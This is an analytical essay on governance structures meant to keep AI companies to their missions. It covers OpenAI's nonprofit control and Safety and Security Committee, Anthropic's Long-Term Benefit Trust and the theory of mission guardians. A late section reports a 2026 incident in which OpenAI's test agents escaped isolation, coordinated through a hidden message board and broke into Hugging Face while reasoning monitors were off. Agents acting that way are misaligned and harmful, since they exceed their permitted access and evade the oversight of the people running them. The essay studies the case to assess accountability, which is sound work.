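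Still, the evidence does not show that the board was trying to stop a particular dangerous release. The dismissal is better evidence of whether guardians can replace a chief executive they distrust than of whether they could have blocked a product. Blocking a product would have threatened fewer people's livelihoods and might have provoked a much smaller revolt.

### The theory that guardians do too little

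In 2017, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift" in companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers a higher price for the shares because it plans to raise profits by doing something harmful. Each shareholder knows that a few shares will not decide the outcome, so even one who dislikes the harm accepts the offer. Directors who want to keep control expect such bids and adopt the harmful strategy themselves. Hart and Zingales suggested several defences a founder could use, including a board like that of a charitable foundation.

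OpenAI had a board of that kind, and it failed anyway. *Amoral Drift* attributes this to the shareholding employees and technology partners mentioned earlier, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Employees who earn only a salary usually prefer a stable company, because they could lose their jobs if a reckless one collapsed. Shares change that preference, because employees who hold them receive a large part of the gain if a gamble succeeds. Skilled AI researchers also have less to fear from failure, since they can quickly find another job. OpenAI had taken power away from ordinary shareholders but had given a financial stake to people who could shut it down by leaving.

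The law professor Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, wrote in December 2023 that even creative structures would "struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much cash. He thought good corporate governance was useful for a transitional phase and wanted government to take on AI safety quickly.

Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* shows with a numerical example that this kind of pressure can defeat even a perfectly public-spirited guardian. A startup can add a safety feature that raises its product's net value to society by 10 units but makes the product less profitable. Its main investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the startup releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing the funding would close the company, an outcome worth 0 to society.

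| Product's value without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardian's choice if free | Guardian's choice under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | Company closes (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with feature (5) | Company closes (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with feature (15) | Release without feature (5) | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in, and is right to, because a less safe product worth 5 is better than no product. Only a guardian who would rather close the company than accept an avoidable risk could resist the threat. Weiss calls such people fundamentalists and thinks their control would be bad for society, since they would also block many useful products.

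The OpenAI director who was prepared to see the company destroyed came close to that position, but still lost. Weiss's example assumes the product disappears if the company closes. If the staff would build the same product elsewhere without the feature, closing the company in the second row is worth −5 to society rather than 0. The guardian's refusal then achieves nothing, and the investors lose everything they put in.

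Investors and founders can exert similar pressure without any votes. Venture capital firms invest in stages, so a startup running short of cash has to listen to them. A founder whose reputation attracts staff and funding can threaten to leave. Weiss concludes that regulators should ask who is indispensable to an AI company rather than who formally controls it.

*Amoral Drift* considers ways to reduce the pressure. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety targets and fewer if accidents happen. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust would measure the results. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually run for about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. A company could also borrow from public-minded lenders to pay suppliers and staff in cash. One proposed type of bond turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would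 dilute everyone else's holdings. Too few lenders would accept those terms to finance a leading AI company.

### The theory that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may be too weak, but argue that they may also go too far. Profit is measurable, so a company can reward its managers for raising it, but nobody can write a similar contract that rewards guardians for benefiting humanity. If investors cannot remove the guardians either, nothing corrects those who misjudge a situation or use the company for their own cause. Fried and Reiter call the guardians "agents without principals", meaning representatives whom nobody can instruct or replace, and doubt that directors chosen by people with money at risk would have caused either crisis.

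Weiss adds that well-meaning guardians may make bad decisions because founders normally know far more about their technology than outside directors do. If the founders say a product is safe, a guardian who suspects them of being motivated by money may wrongly block it. This gap in knowledge matters most when the danger is technical, as with an AI system that might escape human control. When a technology is simple but its social effects are subtle, a guardian with experience of public policy may judge better than the founders.

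For OpenAI, Fried and Reiter base their claim of double trouble on what happened after Altman returned. Most of the guardians left, and Sutskever and Murati later started competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the guardians' attempt to increase safety therefore seemed to have harmed it.

This evidence is fairly weak. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return and stayed until 2024. Researchers worried about safety had also been leaving OpenAI for years, and some founded Anthropic in 2021. The crisis may well have sped up later departures, but nobody can say how safe OpenAI would have become if the board had done nothing.

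A more basic problem with using these two cases as evidence that guardians do too much is that the guardians could start a dispute but lacked the power to win it. Unilever arranged for the ice cream to stay on sale in Israel permanently, and the staff and Microsoft got Altman reinstated. Neither company provides a clear case of guardians doing too much, in which they got their way and the result was bad for the public.

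Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that good directors don't start fights they are likely to lose. On this view, the guardians' mistake was to ignore how others would respond, and directors with something to lose would have been more careful. This is a good argument for choosing guardians with experience running large organisations and making them explain their decisions, but a weaker one for letting investors dismiss them.

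### How much can two failures prove?

Fried and Reiter argue that the only two companies whose investors had no legal means of removing the guardians both suffered public crises, and that investors and regulators should take this seriously. They do not claim that guardians always fail. Two cases show that guardians can backfire, but not how often they do. If only 22% of such companies ever had a crisis, two companies picked at random would both have one about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest risk to near certainty, even if an ice-cream maker and an AI laboratory belong in the same sample. Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic for a similar reason.

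The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Ben & Jerry's guardians worked with Unilever for about 21 years before the arrangement broke down, longer than many ordinary business partnerships last. By the board's account, they saved a factory during that time. Private compromises leave few traces, while boycotts and dismissals of chief executives attract publicity, so the record probably understates what guardians achieve.

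A fair test would also compare these companies with similar ones that have ordinary boards, since those companies have crises too. In 1985, for example, Apple's board backed its chief executive against Steve Jobs, and Jobs left with several employees to start a competitor.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Foundations and trusts control some large companies without much trouble. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate company, and uses its income to run a school for children in need. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The foundation's stated aims are to give the business a stable basis and to support medical research, diabetes hospitals and other good causes. *Amoral Drift* cites research finding that foundation-controlled companies do relatively well financially, and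 that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps.

Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's investors should take little comfort from this. Hershey's trustees need the chocolate company to make money, because its profits pay for the school. Novo Nordisk's foundation likewise depends on income from its company to fund research. But an AI company's guardians may have to forgo profit to do their job. When Novo Nordisk's foundation forced out the chair and several directors in late 2025, the dispute was about how to restore the company's commercial position, a goal that other investors shared.

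Interests sometimes diverge even at these companies. In 2002 Hershey's trustees decided to sell the company so that the school's wealth would not depend on a single business. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community, the trustees gave up, and the price fell back to $65. A 2008 study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Here a public official overrode both the guardians and the investors, and the decision held partly because a chocolate factory could not quickly move to a competitor.

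### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

The evidence also leaves out most companies, which never get guardians, often because their funders refuse. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried for years to get them. Its founders believed that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI, and they proposed a more independent legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, without ordinary shareholders. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff the previous month. Instead, a council made up largely of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

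DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google already owned it. In 2019 it lost £477 million, while its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Ben & Jerry's directors had negotiated their powers before the sale, when Unilever still needed their agreement. OpenAI's board had control from the start because OpenAI began as a charity. It seems that founders can usually obtain guardians only before they accept an owner's money, when they also know least about what the guardians will have to decide.

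Weiss expects few ordinary startups to adopt mission guardians. Investors who give up control usually want a lower share price in return, and only founders with exceptional reputations can persuade them to accept an unusual structure on good terms. Sutskever and Murati could probably have persuaded investors, but Gioino reports that neither gave their new company mission guardians. Regulators who rely on guardians would therefore depend on a safeguard that most AI companies are unlikely to adopt.

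### The dilemma of the kill switch

Anthropic's failsafe can end a deadlock between guardians and investors by letting a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch and consider it the main reason Anthropic is less likely than OpenAI to have a crisis. Guardians who know that investors can dismiss them will try to persuade rather than dictate, and will back down before a dispute escalates. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this also leaves guardians with less power to protect the public. But they think investors would rarely use the switch when humanity was really in danger, because investors would share the concern or fear public anger and government intervention.

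The earlier launch example, in which a $500 billion company stood to gain $10 billion, shows why this may be too optimistic. If the chance of disaster is above 2%, investors and guardians both oppose the launch, so the guardians make no difference. Between 0.2% and 2%, the launch benefits the company but not society. Guardians who block it are doing their job, and investors have a financial reason to remove them. Outside that range, investors and society agree about the launch, so the switch threatens the guardians only when the public needs them to block it.

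Investors' other holdings soften this conclusion somewhat. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would suffer from a disaster that damaged the whole economy. Suppose the AI company's shareholders would bear a tenth of the $4.5 trillion of damage that the company could not pay for. A disaster would then cost them:

$500 billion + $450 billion = $950 billion.

Their break-even risk would fall from 2% to about 1.05% ($10 billion ÷ $950 billion). They would now oppose a launch with a 1.5% chance of disaster, but would still gain from one with a 1% chance. Founders and employees with most of their wealth in the company would have much less reason to be cautious.

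The guardians' independence also depends on how large a majority is needed to remove them. If removal takes 85% of the votes, anyone who controls a little over 15% can protect them. If it took 51%, they would be nearly as dependent on investors as an ordinary board. A high threshold protects reckless guardians as well as wise ones.

Even without a kill switch, guardians whom investors cannot legally remove may still lose their posts. At OpenAI, 91% of the staff signed the letter, which worked like an unwritten kill switch. Magnum removed Ben & Jerry's guardians by changing the bylaws, although a court may yet rule that it had no right to. A written switch at least settles in advance who can remove the guardians and how large a majority they need. At OpenAI, the people who could most easily leave decided the outcome, and they had no duty to consider anyone outside the company.

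## Does OpenAI's nonprofit control the company's safety decisions?

When Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still had full legal control of the business. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. But in the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. OpenAI accepted these terms because the attorneys general of two states could have challenged the plan in court.

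### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no owners, and its directors must use its property for a stated purpose. If they neglect that purpose, the state's attorney general can sue them, but the people the charity is supposed to benefit usually cannot. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable property in California, including that of out-of-state charities. Pennsylvania's attorney general used similar authority to stop the sale of Hershey in 2002.

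Attorneys general have this authority over OpenAI's structure because the company began as a charity, and none has it over the structure of Anthropic, which has never been one.

Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the deal. In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. That October, Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection on nearly the same conditions. The two documents are known as the restructuring agreements. Both officials agreed not to oppose the plan in return for about 20 commitments, but neither endorsed it.

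### What changed

Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy lawyers, opposed OpenAI's first restructuring proposal. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with that proposal and the old structure.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | In safety and security decisions |
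| Nonprofit's control | Full | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block releases |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes | Almost none | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreements |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About $30 billion, according to press reports | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit also lost the right OpenAI had reserved for it to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Outside safety and security, the company's directors now balance the mission against profit, as directors of any other public benefit corporation do. Not For Private Gain criticizes the extension of this balancing to lobbying, where the public and the shareholders may well want different laws.

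The warrant gives the foundation more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the foundation for favouring speed over caution.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the new structure is the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and that the foundation has become one of the best-funded charities ever. The old board's defeat in 2023 lends some support to his case for the new structure, because a narrower power that staff and investors have accepted could protect the public better than a broad one nobody can use.

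### Shares and directors

The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue other shares that can vote on electing directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

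Other shareholders have one way to push back. The company's charter lets a two-thirds shareholder vote remove a director, though these votes cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, the opponents would need:

66.7% ÷ 74% = 90% of all the other shares.

Shareholders can remove the company's directors, but the foundation would choose the replacements, and shareholders cannot dismiss the foundation's own directors. Their power to override the mission is therefore much weaker than it would be if they could directly remove the people charged with protecting it.

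### The duty to consider only the mission

The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important of the concessions.

In the launch example, a director under this duty could not treat the $10 billion gain as a reason to launch, and would have to count all $5 trillion of damage, not only the part the company would pay.

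The duty still leaves directors a lot of room. As at any public benefit corporation, a director who sincerely believes that a launch is best for humanity can vote for it. The better reading is that directors may not take the foundation's financial gains into account, because the foundation is itself a stockholder. But no court has considered the point, and a director might argue that profit serves the mission, since Taylor writes that the foundation's charitable work will grow with the value of its shares.

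The agreements impose the duty on directors but not on engineers and managers, who make most of the decisions about how to test a model and when to stop.

### The power to halt a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. At first it only made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, when the board gave it the powers that the restructuring agreements later preserved.

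The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the foundation and the company also gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

Judged against the launch example, this is a strong power, because the committee can use it before the harm occurs and does not have to prove that a model breaks any rule. But nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can say exactly how far it extends, because OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution of September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority, or explained what it counts as a safety or security matter.

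### Directors, reports and notice

The SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The first chair under the agreements is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Within a year, at least one more foundation director had to serve only on the foundation's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

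The company must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and directors from the foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. During those 21 days, Bonta can hire experts at the foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court.

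The memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to tell Bonta about a safety incident or a planned release. The two attorneys general get advance notice of changes to the structure, but if the structure fails, they may learn about it from the news.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreements

The memorandum sets no fine or other penalty. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could seek an order requiring OpenAI to keep a particular promise. A duty to publish a report or appoint a director would be fairly easy to enforce, but proving that directors had secretly weighed profit in a safety decision would be much harder.

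The attorneys general can also use ordinary charity law against the foundation's directors. Courts can remove these directors, make them repay losses or order them to carry out their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could therefore intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. In principle, this power gives the public more protection than PBC status, which only stockholders can enforce. But a lawsuit takes time, and the attorneys general would first need to know what the committee had decided and why.

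Bonta's promise not to object also depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him. But a court would probably be reluctant to reverse the restructuring now, because investors put $122 billion into the company in March 2026.

Ending the memorandum requires written agreement from both sides, which makes it harder to escape than a charter that directors and shareholders can amend. A future attorney general could still agree to release the company. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, so the voters of two states have some control over who enforces OpenAI's mission on behalf of all humanity.

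State officials who want to keep a large employer also have some reason not to press OpenAI too hard. Several of the memorandum's opening paragraphs describe the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta lists the company's commitment to stay in the state alongside its commitments on charity and safety.

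### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in federal court to enforce its charitable mission, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the purpose of his donations. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The decision therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the new structure was good for the public.

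The trial nevertheless revealed more about the SSC than OpenAI had published. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He added that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) finds this testimony encouraging and reproduces it in its review of the structure's first eleven months.

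The committee's delay of two models is the best evidence that the foundation has real influence. It also partly answers a criticism from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring closed, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the public can't judge how much influence the delays show, because Kolter did not disclose details such as which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what danger. A two-week wait for missing test results would show that the procedure works, but it would be little evidence that the committee could refuse a release worth billions of dollars.

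Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit does not need to do its own safety research, but its main remaining power over the business is to check the company's safety work, and Taylor's description leaves out that power.

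### The same people on both boards

By October 2026 the foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy scorecard marking a year since the agreements. If the other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, wanted to replace a company director over safety, they would need four of the nine to join them to reach six votes, assuming a simple majority decides. The nine would also be judging their own work, since they help run the company that the foundation supervises.

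Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted such ties for six of the ten directors serving in September, before Christiano joined. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, Adam D'Angelo's company is a major customer, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 lead banks that buy OpenAI's products. These ties do not prove that anyone has voted improperly, but they suggest that the company has too much freedom to decide which of its own directors are independent.

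The advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who help run a company learn far more about it than outsiders do. The agreements let Kolter observe the company's meetings, which is meant to provide this knowledge without divided loyalty. Letting more directors observe would have been better than having nine people serve on both boards and take an annual course about their conflicting duties.

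The foundation could also hire people to examine the company's work. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to do this. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

The agreements require the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably requests, and the foundation's board makes the final decision in a dispute. The foundation also owns shares worth nearly $200 billion. If the committee lacks staff, it is because the board has not made staffing a priority, not because of the agreements.

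Christiano joined the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards and will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement.

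OpenAI would probably not have appointed Christiano if it wanted a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. But he has only one vote on the board, and he asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. The most important evidence of that kind dates from two months before he joined.

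### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on a computer over many steps. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the open internet. They evidently attacked Hugging Face to look for material that would help with their test.

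About 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving one another messages on a shared internal system | |
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in that system to reach the internet | Around this time an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
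| 27 June | Agents kept using the system, which they had compromised the day before | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to the test but advised that they need not stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the system | Responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control, and took it offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs |
| 8–13 July | Agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | |
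| 19–21 July | | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, linked it to the attack, told Hugging Face and then the public |

An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access about 46 days before the break-in began on 11 July. Responders knew of a serious compromise six days before the break-in, and the company restarted the tests four days before it. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed it.

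OpenAI presents the incident as an unintended result of routine testing. In its report, it stresses that the main model was a research prototype not meant for release, that customers' data was unaffected and that the protections on its public products would have detected the behaviour. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out plans for better security, monitoring and alignment.

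Critics put more of the blame on management. Not For Private Gain thinks the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It points out that OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models used internally, yet the monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run during these tests. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, likewise concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the people who designed the tests and chose to continue them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report included none of the employees' reasoning.

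The last complaint matters because the main question about accountability is why someone restarted the tests on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline does not explain it. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, and the agents found a different one, so the responders may have honestly believed that they had fixed an ordinary security flaw. In that case, the restart would be a serious misjudgement but not a choice of profit over safety. If the purpose was to keep a valuable model on schedule, the restart would look much worse under the duty to consider only the mission, at least if a director had approved it.

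Models from Anthropic and Meta also entered other organisations' systems during tests that summer, after a contractor's mistakes left the models connected to the internet. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as the most serious, because the agents escaped confinement, cooperated on a large scale and affected the training of a new model. OpenAI also had early warnings.

### What did the committee know?

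On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident. OpenAI has not said whether anybody told the committee about the internet access in May, the alert in June or the compromise in early July, so it is unclear whether the committee had a chance to prevent the incident.

The committee probably did not know of the danger, since OpenAI says that even its incident-response leaders missed the significance of the messages. If so, the check failed before the committee could act, because nobody had reported the danger to it. If managers did tell the committee and it let the tests continue, its judgement failed.

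The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, also doesn't help with an incident like this, because the attack came from an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could probably have required better isolation or closer monitoring. But it would have needed rules on which incidents staff must report, and someone with time to read the reports. Neither the agreements nor anything OpenAI has published shows that such rules existed before July.

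The committee's sources of information may also have become weaker. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. In October, a dispute began over OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff who had been involved in investigating the attack. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), three former employees published a letter about the allegations against them, and OpenAI replied with a memo and a public statement. The dispute does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for raising concerns, but employees who fear punishment will be less willing to take bad news to the committee.

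After the attack, OpenAI paused some work on Astra, its next major model, and started rewriting its safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. According to a TechCrunch story that Sizov (2026) republished in Ukrainian, the SSC had the final say on that release, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. Approving Astra was probably the committee's most important decision since the restructuring. The committee may have examined the model thoroughly and had good reasons to approve it, but the public has seen no account of those reasons.

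Public authorities have been more demanding. The Federal Trade Commission, several state attorneys general and a Senate subcommittee opened inquiries. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena, and California sued it in November. These officials can compel documents and testimony, so they are more likely than the foundation to tell the public who knew what before the attack, but they acted only after it had happened.

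OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, begun in November, that lets researchers from four outside organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors could give the SSC the independent information it seems to have lacked in July. But the restructuring agreements do not require the programme, so OpenAI could end it without breaching them.

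### How much the public can check

In September, Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers who followed the company closely, reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It could confirm only five as kept. It rated three as possibly broken: the duty to consider only the mission, the resources for the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. It marked eight more as "presumed compliant", mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise.

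In a tax form published in November 2025, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the summary of its mission (Fortune, 2026), but this did not alter anyone's legal duties. The agreements tie the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation rather than to its tax forms, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring. The omission may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it is weak evidence for the popular accusation, made in *OpenAI Report Card*, that OpenAI removed safety from its mission.

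The first annual report should have answered some of these questions. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, so the report was due by late October 2026 if the year runs from that date. The company had not published one by September and does not appear to have done so since. If it has missed the deadline, the breach would be easy to prove and remedy, so it would be a good test of whether the attorneys general will enforce the agreements. Even a report published on time might reveal little, because the memorandum does not specify what it must contain. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover the SSC's staff, its decisions and what the company told the SSC about the July attack.

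### Would nonprofit control survive a stock market listing?

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August, its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

The agreements do not end the foundation's control if OpenAI goes public. The foundation would keep its Class N shares, and the company could not let new investors vote for directors without the foundation's written approval. Going public might make the structure easier to check, because the prospectus would have to describe it and would probably include the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. OpenAI has not confirmed that this contract will stay in force after a listing.

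Issuing new shares would somewhat weaken the foundation's protection against shareholder votes. Not For Private Gain estimates that the fundraising in March 2026 may already have reduced the foundation's stake from 26% to about 22.3%. With that stake, removing a company director the foundation supports would take about 86% of the other shares (66.7 ÷ 77.7), down from 90%. If a listing added new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the foundation's stake would fall to about 20%, and the required portion of other shares to roughly 83%. Investors would still find such a majority very hard to assemble.

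The foundation could also give up control voluntarily. Investors might pay more for shares in a company that a nonprofit doesn't control, which would raise the value of the foundation's own large stake. Its directors could argue that the extra money would do more good than keeping the Class N shares. Nine of the eleven directors who would vote on this also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice, but the agreements do not give them a veto. To stop the change, they would have to persuade a court that the directors had breached their duty to the mission.

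## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic did not begin as a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission the way California's and Delaware's supervise OpenAI's. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders also gained a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when commercial pressure and the mission conflict, and the answer depends on which decision is at issue.

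### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. During a 2023 funding round, Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trust elect and remove directors.

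The trust gained its board seats in stages, as Anthropic reached certain dates and funding targets, and was due to elect a majority of directors within four years. Anthropic staged the change because it wanted time to correct an experimental design. It also believed that a young company works best when few people have a say in its decisions, but needs more checks as its effects on society grow. The same funding round gave investors a board seat of their own.

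The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to make the company balance its public benefit with the interests of its stockholders and the people it affects. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

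Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. Under the failsafe, however, a large enough majority of stockholders can make changes on its own. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the required majority grows over time because the company learns from experience and because commitment becomes more important as the technology grows more powerful.

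### Five classes of stock

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires them | Full |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders jointly | 50.1% of general votes | None |
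| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

General votes decide shareholder proposals and fill the three board seats that the trust does not control. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the founders' share in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A majority of the founders, currently four of the seven, decides how to vote the share. If they cannot form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. New stock cannot dilute the share, and it expires once the founders' joint holding company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

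Ordinary investors therefore have very little formal influence. The prospectus warns that buyers of Class A shares will usually be unable to change the result of a stockholder vote. Amazon and Google, two of the strategic partners, hold Class N shares, which generally gain votes only if the partners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer, which converts them to Class A.

The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million shares, all Class N. They make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders' combined stake is therefore roughly:

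(7 × 240 million) ÷ 17 billion = 10%.

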